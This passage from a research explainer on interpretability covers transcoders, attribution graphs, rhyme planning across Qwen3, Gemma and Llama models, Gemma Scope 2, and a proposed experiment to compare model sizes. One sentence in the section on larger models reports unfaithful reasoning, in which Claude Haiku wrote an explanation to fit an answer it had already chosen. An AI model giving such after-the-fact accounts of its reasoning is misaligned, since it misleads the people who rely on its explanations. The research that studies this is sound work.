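Those four include the whole comparison between the two Qwen3 sizes. Steering affected the 0.6B model more than the 1.7B model on both rhymes, and Jacopin takes this to mean that effects don't increase steadily with size. But steering never raised the word's probability above five in a million in either model. The test also measured how easily a feature can promote the next word, not planning, so it doesn't conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning increases with size.

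### How the search changes the result

The evidence on search methods is clearer, because researchers can change the method while keeping the model and the transcoder fixed. In one comparison on Llama 3.2 1B, Jacopin ranked features automatically and steered with the top five. This raised the target word's probability by 0.986 with PLTs, but by less than 0.000001 with the CLT.

The cause was the ranking, which was based only on what each CLT feature writes to its own layer. After Jacopin included later layers, the same CLT raised the probability by 0.87 to 0.92. On Gemma, automatic ranking failed with both types of transcoder, although features chosen by hand had raised the probability to 0.457.

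Mistakes can also make a mechanism appear where there is none. Jacopin's earlier code had given the Gemma CLT the vector from after each MLP instead of the one from before it. Three rhyme features then seemed active at the end of the prompt, but with the correct input their activations were exactly zero. The steering results had not revealed the error, which Jacopin found by checking whether the CLT could reconstruct the MLP's output.

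These examples show that failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence that a model lacks it. An attribution graph of a couplet would test whether the search missed a rhyming mechanism in Gemma.

### Do the missing mechanisms return in larger models?

The differences come partly from the models and partly from the transcoders, but few people have been able to study the question. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nobody appeared to have published transcoders for Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B by October 2025. Hanna and Ameisen wrote in 2026 that circuit studies of open models above 8 billion parameters were still rare.

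Their own study used PLTs for five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Every PLT had 163,840 features per layer, although larger models have longer activation vectors and probably more concepts to represent. If anything, this should have made planning features harder to find in the larger models, yet those models had more of them. The number of features per PLT therefore doesn't explain why larger models had more planning features, though reconstruction quality might still differ between models.

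Planning over a whole line remained rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model. But Maar and colleagues' steering vectors, which don't require transcoders, had a clear effect at the line break in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Arora and colleagues also found two-step recall in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

Some behaviours are hard to study because the open models can't perform the task well enough. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of unfaithful reasoning, in which Haiku wrote an explanation to fit an answer it had already chosen. They say Qwen3 models up to 14B struggle with tasks this complex.

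Researchers can now study the larger Gemma 3 models with Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released on 19 December. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes PLTs for every layer of the base and instruction-tuned models with 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The PLTs have 16k or 256k features per layer and a target L0 of 10 or 100, and are available with or without skip connections.

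The collection has CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models. McDougall and colleagues compared CLTs with PLTs on one acronym prompt, using the tuned 1B model. Fewer nodes accounted for the same share of influence in the CLT graphs, and skip connections helped both types. Anyone who compares Gemma 3 27B with Haiku will have to use PLTs on Gemma, so the two models will still differ in transcoder type as well as size.

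For the tuned models, the team started with the base models' transcoders and trained them further on conversations that included Gemma's own replies. This avoids the mismatch that makes refusal hard to trace in Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* demonstration focuses on safety-relevant features in the tuned 27B model. One of the open problems McDougall and colleagues list is whether Gemma 3 4B adds numbers the way Claude Haiku does.

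### An experiment to separate the explanations

Gemma 3 offers the best chance of a fair comparison, because one team trained transcoders for all its sizes. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as rhyming or declining to answer questions about invented people, and give hundreds of prompts to every model. Record which prompts each model handles correctly. The Dallas question can serve as a check that the method works.
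2. Trace the successful prompts with PLTs that have similar L0 values and reconstruction errors. A large model may need more features than a small one to reach the same quality.
3. Look for the mechanism using a rule fixed in advance. Set its features to zero and report the change in probability, along with results for random features.
4. Repeat the test while changing only one factor at a time, such as the number of transcoder features, the search method, or the choice between the base and tuned model.

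The researcher should report results both for all the prompts each model answered correctly and for only those that every model answered correctly. The shared prompts are likely to be easy, since the smallest model can answer them, and a large model may answer them from memory.

Some variation will be due to chance. For one combination of settings, Gemma Scope 2 includes CLTs trained with different random seeds for the 270M and 1B models. Comparing the graphs that the same model's CLTs produce for the same prompt would show how much the seed alone can change a graph.

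Researchers also need to know how often the method finds a mechanism that exists in the model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest training a made-up fact into a model and testing whether interpretability tools can find it. Researchers could use the same approach to estimate how often an attribution graph misses a known step.

A small group could run this experiment. Hanna and Ameisen say that their experiments on five models need about 3 TB of disk space and a GPU with at least 40 GB of memory, and take about a day on a 140 GB GPU. The larger Gemma 3 models would need more. The experiment would not fully separate the effects of size and training, because models in one family can also be trained on different amounts of text.

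### What a null result on a 2B model says about Claude

Failing to find a mechanism in a graph is weak evidence that the small model lacks it, and even weaker evidence that Claude does. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that Gemma has a mechanism, and that if it does, a graph would reveal it on one prompt in four, which is roughly Anthropic's success rate on Haiku. After one graph that doesn't show the mechanism, the chance that Gemma has it falls only to 43%.

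The chance of missing the mechanism would fall to about 5% after ten such graphs, but only if each prompt gave an independent chance of finding it. If the transcoder lacks the necessary feature, all ten graphs will miss the mechanism for the same reason. Testing a second transcoder may then be more useful than tracing another ten prompts.

Even strong evidence that Gemma lacks a mechanism would show only that a model can work without it, not that Haiku also lacks it or that the mechanism is an artifact of Anthropic's CLT.

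If tracing made every rhyming model appear to plan whole lines, Haiku's rhyme graphs would be weak evidence that Haiku plans. Hanna and Ameisen used the same tracing algorithm on Qwen3 and rarely found such plans, which is some evidence that tracing doesn't have this bias. But they used PLTs, so their result doesn't rule out a bias specific to CLTs.
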